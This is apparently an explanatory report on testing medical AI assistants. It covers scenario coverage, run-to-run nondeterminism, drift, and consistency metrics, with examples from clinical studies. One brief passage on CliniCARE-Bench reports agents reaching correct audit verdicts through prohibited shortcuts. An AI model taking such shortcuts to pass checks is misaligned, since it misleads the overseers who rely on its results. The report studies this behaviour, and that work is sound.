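The layers help testers find the cause of a failure and are a reminder to test more than the model. For example, if the assistant's reply ends with "call an ambulance now" but the phone app cuts off the last line, a test of the model alone will still pass.

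The MATRIX library has no entries on privacy, bias or changes after an update, all of which Zhou's categories cover. This is partly because Lim and colleagues looked for hazards within a single conversation. Testers can only detect bias by comparing how the system treats two patients, and instability by comparing two versions of the system.

However, the categories are too broad to replace a hazard analysis. For example, the category "harmful or out-of-scope advice" would not by itself lead anyone to write a scenario about a sudden headache. Zhou sets no pass marks and notes that nobody has yet evaluated the framework across several organisations. The framework seems most useful as a checklist for a scenario set that testers have built from situations.

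### Coverage

Coverage is the share of items on a given list that a set of scenarios tests. A set with at least one scenario for each of the 40 MATRIX hazards covers 100% of that list, even if the list omits other hazards. A coverage figure therefore means little unless testers also say which list they used.

They can count hazards, input types, or combinations of circumstances. Testers cannot run every combination, so pairwise testing requires only that every pair of values occurs together in at least one test. It relies on the assumption that most faults need only one or two conditions to appear. Four tests are enough for three factors:

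| Test | Chest pain | Sweating | Mentions a heavy dinner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no. If the assistant goes wrong whenever a patient with chest pain mentions dinner, test 3 can reveal it.

Eight tests are enough to cover all 760 pairs of values for 20 yes–no factors. Every factor is "no" in test 1. In the other seven tests, each factor is "yes" exactly four times, and no two factors are "yes" in the same four tests. This is possible because there are 35 ways to choose four tests out of seven. Any two factors are both "no" in test 1, and both "yes" in at least one other test, because two groups of four tests cannot fit into seven without overlapping. Since the groups are the same size but not identical, each also includes a test that the other lacks,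 which gives the yes–no and no–yes pairs.

Pairwise test sets can easily miss a failure that needs three conditions. In the small table, no patient has chest pain, sweats and mentions dinner. An assistant that attributes the symptoms to indigestion only when all three occur together would pass all four tests. The table also has no patient with chest pain alone. Testers cannot rule out such three-way faults in a language model by reading code.

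In medicine, the 20 factors could be symptoms. Tests 2 to 8 would then each describe a patient with about eleven of them. Hardly any real patients have that many, and Menzel and colleagues require scenarios to be free of inconsistencies. The symptoms would also mask one another. The assistant will probably tell a patient with chest pain and ten other complaints to call an ambulance, so the test won't show how it handles the other ten.

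Pairwise testing suits circumstances better than symptoms because the patient's age group, message length, spelling quality and whether a relative is writing can combine almost freely. A doctor can choose a plausible set of symptoms, and testers can use eight tests to vary the circumstances around it. They still need to run each test several times.

### Hazards nobody thought of

The main objection to scenario testing is that it covers only the dangers scenario writers can imagine. If nobody in the MATRIX workshops thought of a hazard, it is not among the 40, and testing for all 40 will not uncover it. The German research group RVS has pointed out that hazard analysis and requirements writing share this problem. Analysts would have to prove a negative to show that nothing is missing.

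ISO 21448 accepts that some hazardous scenarios will remain unknown and devotes a separate chapter to them. ASAM's *Automotive Industry Insights* summarises the aim as safe behaviour in known scenarios and a sufficiently low likelihood of meeting unknown, unsafe ones. Developers therefore need sources of scenarios other than their own imagination, and some idea of how much is still missing.

Records of real use can help with both. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) describes how engineers record test drives, pick out concrete scenarios and assign each to an existing or new logical scenario. A health service could sort the assistant's conversations into input types in the same way.

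The number of types that turn up only once gives a rough measure of how often unseen types occur. Suppose testers sort 2,000 randomly chosen conversations and find six such types. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, gives a chance of 6 ÷ 2,000, or 0.3%, that the next conversation belongs to an unseen type. If the service handles 10,000 conversations a month, the testers should expect about 30 to belong to types they have never seen. The estimate depends on how finely they divide the types, doesn't distinguish harmless types from deadly ones, and doesn't help before launch.

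Incident reports are a good complement because they concentrate on harm. ISO 21448 includes monitoring after release, and Zhou adds previously observed failures to the fixed set that testers rerun after each update. But before there is a report, somebody has to suffer harm or come close to it, and somebody has to connect that with the software. If the woman with the headache takes ibuprofen and dies in the night, her family may never learn that she had asked the assistant.

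Workshops can find hazards before anyone is hurt if the participants don't all think alike. The MATRIX workshops included only one clinician, which is a weak basis for a library meant to serve ten clinical settings. Patients also notice different things than clinicians do. Lim and colleagues asked 13 members of the public to judge how realistic some conversations were, and one remarked that people with little trust in the NHS may give short answers. None of the 17 input types describes a patient who holds back out of mistrust, though such a patient might well fail to mention the most important symptom.

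Testers can also generate new scenarios from old ones. ISO 34502 recommends varying the properties of known hazardous scenarios to explore unknown ones, and includes an annex on random testing within set limits. Feier and colleagues, who work at the medical AI company John Snow Labs, similarly varied medical scenarios through controlled edits to the wording, the patient's demographic details or the facts supplied. Three clinicians prepared 1,500 scenarios in nine categories, and the team drew 690 at random to test eleven models. Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025, averaged 0.973 out of 1 but scored zero on at least one scenario, a failure that a smaller set could easily have missed.

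Each edit, however, starts from an existing scenario. A thousand variations on the message about a tight chest will not include one from a patient who missed an insulin injection and asks whether to take a double dose.

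## Why the same input gives different outputs

A tester who sends the assistant the same message about a tight chest ten times may get ten different replies. The model may pick words partly by chance, and rounding in the arithmetic can change which word it picks when two are almost equally likely. The model may also have received different text along with the message each time, or the supplier may have changed the system between runs.

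### Sampling and temperature

Suppose the reply to a patient's message so far reads "You should see a doctor" and only three words can follow: "now" (60%), "today" (30%) and "tomorrow" (10%). The software draws one at random in these proportions, which engineers call sampling. About three in ten patients who send this message will be told "today".

Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. The probabilities come from scores that the model gives the possible tokens. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ, its probability at temperature *T* is

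*p*ᵢ = e^(*z*ᵢ/*T*) ÷ Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

This amounts to raising each original probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results to add to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the power is 2, so the three probabilities become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing each by their total, 0.46, gives the figures in the third row.

| Temperature | "now" | "today" | "tomorrow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
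| 0.2 | 97.0% | 3.0% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 78.3% | 19.6% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 47.3% | 33.4% | 19.3% |

The formula doesn't work at a temperature of zero, so the software takes the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding. At a low temperature above zero, the output can still vary because a reply involves many draws. If a reply contains 20 choices like this one, the chance of drawing the most probable token every time at a temperature of 0.2 is 0.97²⁰, or 54%.

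Testers can sometimes repeat the draws exactly by fixing the seed, the number from which a computer generates its "random" sequence. They can't always choose the temperature. AWS's model card *Claude Fable 5*, for an Anthropic model launched in June 2026, says customers must set it to 1.0 or leave it unset. Users in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5 models* quote an error message showing that GPT-5 mini accepts only a temperature of 1. Anthropic warns in its reference for programmers that even a temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee identical replies.

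### Rounding and server load

Outputs can still vary at temperature 0, even though greedy decoding involves no chance. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total.

A computer that keeps three significant digits can get different results when it adds 1,000, 4 and 4, depending on the order. If it works from left to right, it gets 1,004 and rounds that to 1,000. The same happens when it adds the second 4, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010. Language models often run in a format called BF16, which has about the same precision.

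Researchers have disagreed about why the order changes. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, pointed to the many calculations a graphics chip (GPU) runs in parallel, whose timing can vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab, quotes that explanation and calls it incomplete. The company ran the same large multiplication 1,000 times on one GPU and got identical results each time.

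Its own explanation is batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and how many depends on demand. When the batch is large, each of the chip's cores can compute whole sums alone. When it is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the software may split a sum between cores and add the subtotals. In the three-digit example, one core adding from left to right gets 1,000. If one core takes the 1,000 and another adds the two fours, the combined total is 1,010. The reply a patient receives can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server, although the content of those people's messages doesn't affect it.

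These differences are harmless when one token is much more probable than the others, but they can reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% on one computer setup, while on another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Because each later token depends on the text before it, the two answers diverged from that point.

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by asking a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model gave 80 distinct replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". This difference was harmless because Queens is part of New York City, but a triage assistant could vary in the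 same way between telling a patient to seek care "today" and "now".

The engineers then rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on batch size, and all 1,000 replies were identical. The change made the server slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on the standard software, 55 seconds on the first deterministic version and 42 seconds on an improved version.

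Hardware also affects the output. Yuan and colleagues ran four open models with greedy decoding on 12 setups, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. One model's accuracy on 30 competition maths problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the setups. A spread that large means the best and worst setups differed by at least six problems.

On a larger set of 500 problems, more than 90% of the same model's answers diverged at some point, but the standard deviation of its accuracy was only about one percentage point. Most of the diverging texts probably reached the same final answer, although gains and losses on different problems may also have cancelled out. Calculating in FP32, a more precise format, cut the share of diverging answers to 2.2% and removed the variation in accuracy on the 30 problems, but it doubled memory use and running time. The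 four models had only seven or eight billion parameters, and the results may differ for the much larger models behind commercial assistants.

Thinking Machines Lab's method gives identical results only on the same hardware and software. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea by using the same order of additions on every chip. The model's main matrix calculations then matched to the last bit on three generations of Nvidia GPUs.

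### Documents, tools and memory

The patient's message is only part of what the model receives. The software around the model usually adds instructions, and may add reference documents, results from other programs and earlier conversation. If any of these changes, the model has a different input even though the patient typed the same words.

In tests by Cooper and colleagues, one model, Llama 3.2, used a template that inserted the current date into its instructions. When a series of tests ran past midnight, the date changed, and the outputs for up to 37.6% of prompts diverged between GPUs, when none would have otherwise. Hardware appeared to be the cause until the researchers held the date constant.

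With a medical assistant, more things can change between runs. Suppose it searches the health service's guidance and gives the model the three most relevant passages. A new leaflet on heartburn could push the passage on heart attacks out of the top three. A tool that looks up pharmacy opening hours may return an error on a busy evening. And if the assistant remembers earlier conversations, then by the second run the man with the tight chest has already reported his symptoms once.

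To measure run-to-run variation, testers should clear the memory before each run and supply stored copies of the documents and tool results. They should also save the complete text sent to the model, because without it they can't tell whether two runs had the same input. But patients will use the live versions, so some tests have to include them.

### Drift

Drift is a change in a system's behaviour over time. Suppliers may alter a model, often without notice, to make it safer or cheaper to run, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026). Many let customers request a fixed version, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that outsiders rarely check whether that version stays the same.

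Near ties are useful for such checks. The 2026 study describes a method that searches for prompts where a tiny change to the model would noticeably shift the output, sends them at intervals, and compares the proportions of different answers. The study tested this method on 131 online model services from 34 providers.

Announced updates can also cause drift. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists differences that appear even if customers change only the model's name in their code. For example, a request that doesn't specify a reasoning effort level now runs at medium, whereas the previous model used high. Staying on an old version only postpones the problem, because providers can shut it down. OpenAI, for example, announced shutdown dates in July and August 2026 for several GPT-5 models.

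A hospital study by Aronson, Machini and colleagues tried to separate drift from run-to-run variation. In *Preparing to Integrate Generative Pretrained Transformer Series 4 models into Genetic Variant Assessment* (2023), a preprint they later extended, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4 models to read scientific articles about genetic variants and decide whether each article contained laboratory evidence of what a particular variant does and, if so, whether that evidence pointed to disease. Geneticists or genetic counsellors had already labelled the 72 test articles, each paired with one variant.

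The researchers set the temperature to 0 and ran the whole test set repeatedly between December 2023 and February 2024. Differences between runs on the same day indicated run-to-run variation, and larger differences between days suggested drift. The clearest data come from 20 runs of GPT-4 Turbo with a fixed seed, five on each of four days. On average, the model found 92.2% of the articles that contained evidence, with a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points, or about one of the 47 articles.

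Other measures were less stable. When the model classified evidence as benign, it was right 76.6% of the time, with a standard deviation of 8.6 points. It classified only about ten articles per run as benign, so one changed label could move the figure by several points.

Aronson and colleagues originally assumed that a single run of the test set would be enough. Before those 20 runs, they had run GPT-4 Turbo only once on each of two dates, and had introduced the fixed seed and a new software library around the second. Performance seemed to drift before the 20 runs and then settle, but they acknowledged that run-to-run variation might explain the drift. They concluded that the system could help staff decide which articles to read first, but should not classify variants automatically.

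Even ten runs per date can suggest drift where there is none. An assistant with a constant 80% chance of advising an ambulance might do so in nine of ten runs one week and seven of ten the next. Two sets of ten runs from this assistant will differ by at least two ambulance recommendations about 39% of the time.

### The argument for deterministic inference

Inference is the process of running a trained model to produce output. An experiment by Thinking Machines Lab shows that engineers can make it deterministic. The lab rejects the view that a little extra variation doesn't matter in systems that already involve chance. If inference is deterministic, running an identical input again on an unchanged system would add no information.

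Getting the same output on every run doesn't show how close the system was to giving a different one. Suppose a deterministic assistant with greedy decoding gives "today" a probability of 51% and "now" 49%. It will advise "today" in all 1,000 runs of the same message. If another patient writes "my chest's tight" instead of "my chest feels tight", the probabilities may reverse, and the assistant will then advise "now". At higher temperatures, a fixed seed only repeats one draw, and a different seed may produce different advice.

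Nor do the 1,000 identical replies count as 1,000 independent runs for the rule of three.

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, argue that deterministic inference should not be the default. They report that models which seemed perfectly reliable on a standard prompt often failed when the researchers reworded or reordered it, and that single deterministic runs underestimated rare, dangerous outputs. These results are good reasons to test many wordings and draw many samples, but weaker reasons to reject reproducible arithmetic, which also works with sampling. A tester can run a message with ten different seeds and later reproduce all ten replies exactly.

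Determinism can also free up runs for other tests. If testers of a variable system can collect only 50 replies, they might send five wordings ten times each. If the deployed system were truly deterministic, they could send 50 wordings once each and learn more about the range of patients it can handle. But the test must use the product's settings, because testing at temperature 0 would never reveal the "tomorrow" that one patient in ten receives at temperature 1.

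Making an assistant deterministic could help or harm patients. If a variable assistant gives dangerous advice in one out of ten replies to a certain message, a deterministic version will give it either to everyone who sends that message or to no one.

The benefits of reproducibility are clearest after something has gone wrong. A developer who can reproduce a dangerous reply can remove one document or instruction at a time until the reply changes. An auditor investigating a patient's death can replay the advice the patient received if the service kept the complete input, the seed and the same version of the system. Cooper and colleagues name health care among the industries that need such replay.

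Determinism also makes exact regression tests possible. These rerun old inputs after a software change and flag any output that differs. If a developer changes only how the phone app displays replies, the model's text should stay identical, so even one altered word is evidence of a mistake. After a model update, though, almost every reply may differ in wording, and someone still has to judge which new replies are worse.

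## Measuring consistency across repeated runs

To compare two assistants, or two versions of one assistant, testers need to quantify how much the advice varies between runs. They can use several measures, and which assistant looks more consistent can depend on the measure.

### Repeatability and reproducibility

FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices defines repeatability as "the closeness of agreement of repeated measurements taken under the same conditions". Reproducibility is agreement under different conditions that the testers specify in advance. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* (Shyr, Ren and colleagues, 2025) applies both definitions to language models.

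Testers who send the message about the tight chest ten times, with the same settings and documents, are measuring repeatability. If they reword the message or change the accompanying instructions, they are measuring reproducibility. A deterministic assistant has perfect repeatability, but its reproducibility is poor if a small rewording changes its advice.

Shyr and colleagues gave three models, all from 2024 or earlier, 518 questions from the US medical licensing examination and 90 real cases of rare disease. They used five sets of instructions, each asking for a different style of diagnostic reasoning, and ran every combination 100 times, producing 912,000 replies. To compare the free-text replies, they used a program that converts each text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts of similar meaning. Their main repeatability score is the average similarity between pairs of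 replies. A separate score measures how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over the possible next tokens.

Replies varied less for the real cases than for the exam questions. Neither repeatability nor reproducibility correlated with diagnostic accuracy.

Similarity of meaning is a risky measure for triage. "Call an ambulance now" and "You don't need to call an ambulance now" share a topic and most of their words, so a program could easily rate them as similar. Testers get a clearer result if they extract the advice from each reply and compare that.

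### Agreement measures on a small table of runs

Suppose testers send the out-of-hours assistant four messages, five times each, and record its advice.

| Message | Correct advice | Advice in five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tight chest and sweating | Ambulance | Ambulance in all five |
| Sudden severe headache | Ambulance | Ambulance four times, same-day care once |
| Fever, back pain and burning urine | Same-day care | Same-day care three times, routine appointment twice |
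| Swollen, painful calf after a long flight | Same-day care | Self-care in all five |

The calf needs same-day care because the cause could be a blood clot.

The simplest measure is the majority share, the proportion of runs that give the most frequent advice. It is 100% for the chest and calf scenarios, 80% for the headache and 60% for the fever, an average of 85%. With few runs, this measure overstates the consistency of an inconsistent system. An assistant that chose between two kinds of advice by coin toss would have an average majority share of 69% over five runs, and would get close to 50% only over many runs.

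Pairwise disagreement is the share of pairs of runs that give different advice. Five runs form ten pairs. For the headache, the single same-day reply differs from each of the four others, so four of the ten pairs disagree, or 40%. Disagreement is 60% for the fever and zero for the chest and the calf, so the average across all four is 25%. For the coin-tossing assistant, pairwise disagreement averages 50% regardless of the number of runs, so testers can compare studies with different numbers of runs.

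Fleiss' kappa adjusts agreement for chance. An assistant that recommends an ambulance to nearly everyone will agree with itself most of the time even if it pays no attention to the symptoms. The formula is

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *P*ₑ)

where *P* is the average pairwise agreement, here 75%. *P*ₑ is the agreement to expect by chance, calculated from how often each kind of advice occurs in the whole table. Of the 20 replies, nine recommend an ambulance, four same-day care, two a routine appointment and five self-care. The chance that two random replies match is therefore 0.45² + 0.20² + 0.10² + 0.25² = 0.315, and kappa is (0.75 − 0.315) ÷ (1 − 0.315), or 0.64. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

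A very consistent assistant can get a low kappa when nearly all the scenarios call for the same advice. Suppose all four messages describe emergencies, and the assistant recommends an ambulance in 19 of the 20 replies. Pairwise agreement is then 90%, but chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is slightly below zero.

Pass@k and pass^k use the column of correct advice, which the calculations so far have not used. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed. In the table, three of the four messages get the correct advice at least once, so pass@5 is 75%. Only the chest message gets it every time, so pass^5 is 25%. The overall success rate is 60% (12 of 20 replies).

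Pass^k is more relevant than pass@k to a medical assistant because a patient receives one reply and can't tell whether it is good. Pass@k suits a programmer who can run five versions of a program and keep the one that works. If an assistant has a 90% chance of success on every message, the chance that all five replies to a message succeed (pass^5) is 0.9⁵, or 59%, while the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@5) is 99.999%.

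The 59% figure holds only if failures are spread evenly over the messages. If the assistant always succeeds on 90% of messages and always fails on the rest, its success rate and pass^5 are both 90%. A 90% success rate is compatible with any pass^5 between 59% and 90%, so testers can't calculate pass^5 from the average and have to repeat the runs.

HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark that scores replies in health conversations against criteria written by doctors, has a worst-of-k score. Testers collect *k* replies to each conversation, keep the lowest score and average these lowest scores across conversations. If replies can only pass or fail, this is the same as pass^k, but worst-of-k can also give partial credit. For example, correct advice could score 1, advice one level too mild 0.5 and anything milder 0.

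| Message | Majority share | Pairwise disagreement | At least one success | All five succeed | Average score | Worst-of-5 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 100% | 0% | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Headache | 80% | 40% | Yes | No | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Fever | 60% | 60% | Yes | No | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Calf | 100% | 0% | No | No | 0 | 0 |
| All four | 85% | 25% | 75% | 25% | 0.675 | 0.5 |

The worst-of-k score and pass^k can only fall as *k* grows, so testers should always state *k*.

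### The outcome-consistency formula

Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by using other software, for instance to change a booking. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues proposed twelve measures of how reliably agents behave. Their measure of outcome consistency asks whether an agent's attempts at a task all succeed or all fail. If *p* is the share of successful runs on a task, the task's score is

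(2*p* − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks.

The formula comes from the variance of a yes/no outcome, *p*(1 − *p*), which is zero when all runs agree and peaks at 0.25 when half of them succeed. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), which equals (2*p* − 1)². In the small table, the chest message scores 1, the headache (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and the fever (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. The calf also scores 1, because the assistant fails every time. The average is 0.60.

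An earlier version of the formula instead divided the sample variance by *p*(1 − *p*), the variance expected at the task's own success rate. Sample variance uses *K* − 1 rather than *K* as its divisor, so for *K* yes/no runs it always equals *K*/(*K* − 1) times *p*(1 − *p*). With five runs, every task with mixed results therefore had a ratio of 1.25 and a score of 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, which the software raised to zero. A task with four successes out of five scored the same as one with three. The overall score was the share of tasks whose runs all agreed, which would have been 0.50 for the small table.

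Rabanser and colleagues corrected this mistake in the final version after four readers pointed it out, and Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains the change. Anyone who compares outcome-consistency scores from different dates should check which formula produced them.

The corrected score contains the same information as the share of run pairs in which one run succeeds and the other fails. With five runs, it equals 1 minus 1.6 times that share. The score still depends on the number of runs. A task that succeeds half the time at random should score zero, but it averages 0.2 with five runs, which can't split evenly.

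Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times, at temperature 0 where the supplier allowed it. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 tasks that require agents to search the web, handle files and reason in several steps. The other, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service, and they used only the 26 tasks that had passed a check for errors.

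Accuracy rose considerably over the two years, but overall reliability, an average of consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only slightly. Agents that could solve a task often solved it in some runs but not others. They tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to solve a problem. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable overall than their predecessors.

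Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect model would need no separate measure of consistency, because it would always succeed, but they argue that current models are far from perfect. Their own scores partly support the objection that measuring accuracy is enough. The four most accurate of the 15 agents in the tracker, with success rates of about 75% to 80%, also have the four highest outcome-consistency scores, from 0.81 to 0.87. But the fifth-highest score, 0.80, belongs to the least accurate agent, which succeeded only 16.7% of the time.

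The formula itself accounts for part of this pattern. An agent with a 50% success rate can score anywhere from 0 to 1, but one with an 80% rate can't score below 0.36, and one with a 16.7% rate can't score below about 0.44. Comparing two agents' consistency is therefore most informative when their success rates are similar.

### Variation in advice to doctors

Findings from customer service and web research may not apply to medicine. In *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) tested six models on four hospital decisions with no agreed answer. They wrote each case as a short vignette, in the style of a busy doctor's question, and asked for a yes or no. They gave each model each vignette five times, always in a new session, for a total of 120 replies. They counted each model's most frequent answer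 to a vignette as its recommendation.

| Decision | Recommendations of the six models | Lowest majority share |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to give blood to a man with heart failure and a haemoglobin of 6.9 | 4 transfuse, 2 observe | 0.6 |
| Whether to restart a blood thinner two days after treatment of a bleeding ulcer | 3 restart, 3 wait | 0.6 |
| Whether to discharge a man recovering from pneumonia whose kidney test has worsened slightly | 3 discharge, 3 keep in | 0.8 |
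| Whether to give a substitute blood thinner around a procedure on the arteries | 1 yes, 5 no | 0.6 |

With five yes/no answers, the lowest possible majority share is 60%, since at least three answers must match. The six models and four vignettes form 24 combinations. All five runs agreed in 12 of them, split four to one in six, and split three to two in the other six. The small table has the same proportion of each split, so it has the same averages, with a majority share of 85% and pairwise disagreement of 25%.

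OpenEvidence, a model specialised in medical literature, was the only one to give the same answer in all five runs of every vignette. Its replies were short and sounded authoritative. Landon and colleagues warned that this style can hide uncertainty, and none of the six models' replies mentioned that the decisions were uncertain. The models date from early 2025, and five runs on four vignettes are too few to rank them.

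In *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, Jo, Chong and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 107 real cases of cancer of the pancreas, bile ducts or nearby organs. A team of surgeons, cancer doctors and other specialists at a South Korean hospital had already discussed the cases. The researchers gave each model every case four times, using the written summary from before the team's meeting. Each time, the model had to choose between surgery, chemotherapy, radiation therapy, active surveillance and further evaluation.

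The main measure was discordance, the share of later replies that recommended something different from the first reply. It ranged from 12.8% for Gemini 3 Pro to 30.2% for GPT-4o.

| Model | Mean discordance | Pairwise agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Agreement with the team, first reply | Agreement with the team, most frequent reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.8% | 87.1% | 0.737 | 67.3% | 74.5% |
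| GPT-5.2 | 22.7% | 74.5% | 0.535 | 68.2% | 68.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.0% | 74.0% | 0.572 | 48.6% | 66.3% |
| GPT-4o | 30.2% | 67.8% | 0.430 | 72.9% | 69.3% |

Gemini 3 Pro was the most consistent model on every measure. GPT-5.2 was more consistent than Claude Sonnet 4.5 by discordance but less consistent by kappa. One reason is that discordance compares later replies with the first. Claude's first replies were unusual, so its later ones often differed from them even when they agreed with each other. Another reason is that kappa corrects for chance agreement. Its formula implies chance agreement of about 45% for GPT-5.2 and 39% for Claude, because GPT-5.2 spread its recommendations less evenly over the options.

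The comparison with the specialists depends even more on the choice of reply. GPT-4o had the highest agreement with the team when each model's first reply was used, and Gemini 3 Pro had the highest when the most frequent reply was used. Switching from the first reply to the most frequent one raised Claude's agreement by nearly 18 percentage points. A study with one run per case would have ranked GPT-4o first and Claude far behind the rest.

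None of these agreement rates is impressive. The team recommended chemotherapy for 77 of the 107 patients, so a program that always answered "chemotherapy" would have agreed with the team 72% of the time. On first replies, only GPT-4o exceeded that rate, by one case.

Jo and colleagues used the models' ordinary websites, as a doctor might. This makes the results realistic, but conditions may have differed between runs. For example, OpenAI's site automatically chose between two variants of GPT-5.2 without showing users which one answered. Some of the variation the study attributes to GPT-5.2 may therefore come from switching between variants.

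### Different orders behind the same verdict

Some clinical agents can also place orders, such as for tests or medicines. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared the orders such agents placed in repeated runs. They used MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which an agent works with a simulated hospital record system and receives a pass or fail for each task. They chose 50 tasks that can involve an order and ran each five times with every combination of two models and two temperatures, for 1,000 runs in total.

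The clearest results come from Llama-3.1-8B at a temperature of 0.7. It placed an order at least once in 43 of the 50 tasks, and in all 43 the orders differed between identical runs. In 26 tasks, it placed an order in some runs and none in others. In 28, a code, recorded value, medicine or dose changed between runs. Pairwise disagreement between its sets of orders was 78%, compared with 33% at a temperature of 0.05.

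In 22 of the 43 tasks, the agent failed the benchmark in all five runs, although its orders differed materially between runs. Judged by verdicts alone, the agent would have appeared perfectly consistent on those tasks. The differences between the orders matter to a hospital because a missing referral and a wrong dose harm patients in different ways and need different safeguards.

Some orders also went to the wrong address in the record system. Bellibatlu and colleagues sent the same order to the correct and incorrect addresses on a real server, which accepted one and rejected the other. MedAgentBench had reported success to the agent for both addresses.

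The models were very small by current standards, with about four and eight billion parameters, and the researchers ran them in compressed form. They passed only 18% to 31% of runs. No agent passed all five runs of a task while changing the substance of its order. The study therefore shows that weak agents fail in inconsistent ways, but gives no evidence that capable agents vary when they succeed. Bellibatlu and colleagues say a stronger set of models might show none of this variation.

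The result also depends on what counts as the same order. The researchers ignored differences in the descriptive label beside a code, such as "Orthopaedic surgical referral" versus "Orthopedic surgery referral". If they had counted these differences, the number of tasks with differing clinical content would have risen from none to 10 of 21 for the Llama model at the lower temperature.

Agents can also reach correct verdicts through bad work. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu et al., 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of hospital records. Accuracy fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points when a correct verdict counted only if the agent had avoided prohibited shortcuts. The benchmark measured the quality of the investigations, not their consistency, but the finding is a good reason to compare the actions of stronger agents as well.

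### How averages hide changes in single cases

Average benchmark scores can look far steadier than these clinical results. Wang and colleagues ran *LiveClin* three times on each of 26 models, mostly at temperature 0. GPT-5 got 35.5%, 35.4% and 35.6% of cases right. No model's best and worst runs differed by more than 0.7 percentage points, or about ten of the 1,407 cases.

A model's average score can stay steady while its answers change, because gains on some cases can offset losses on others. If a model had an independent, even chance of getting each of 100 of the 1,407 cases right on every run, and the rest never changed, about 50 cases would switch between right and wrong from one run to the next. But the standard deviation of its score would be only five cases, or 0.36 percentage points. OpenAI's o3 scored 35.7%, 35.2% and 35.9%, which is a standard deviation of about the same size. Most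 of the other models varied less, and at temperature 0 their answers may have been nearly identical, but the averages alone can't confirm it.

*HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of how well language models operate particle physics software, measured how much both overall scores and individual task results changed between runs. Ten models attempted 28 tasks five times each. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average scores had a standard deviation of only 0.013 between runs, and no model's number of passes varied by more than three. Yet in 49 of the 280 model-task pairs (17.5%), the five attempts included both passes and failures.

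Averages over many scenarios can also hide where the variation is. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) ran a system called Astra Max five times on 29 scientific tasks, three of them medical. Four of the tasks accounted for 71% of the variation between repeated runs. If the four unstable scenarios in a medical set were all emergencies, a high average consistency would make the system look safer than it is. Testers should report the average alongside a list of every scenario in which the result changed.

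### When clinicians also disagree

Landon and colleagues chose decisions on which doctors are known to differ. If one doctor would transfuse a patient and another would wait, it may seem unfair to fault a model for recommending each some of the time. On this view, the model's variation reflects real uncertainty in medicine, which an assistant that always gave the same answer would hide.

If ten doctors split six to four and a model splits the same way over ten runs, the model has captured the range of opinion, but a patient or doctor who asks once sees only one answer and won't know about the split. Shyr and colleagues also note that clinicians can explain their reasoning and put a disagreement in context. A doctor who advises waiting before a transfusion can say why and remember the reason the next day, while a model that gave the same advice may recommend the transfusion with equal conviction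 in a new session.

Inconsistency also raises a question of fairness. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that approves three of five identical refund requests, so customers with the same claim get different outcomes. It is similarly unfair if one of two patients with the same symptoms gets a same-day appointment and the other waits a week, even if a doctor could defend either decision.

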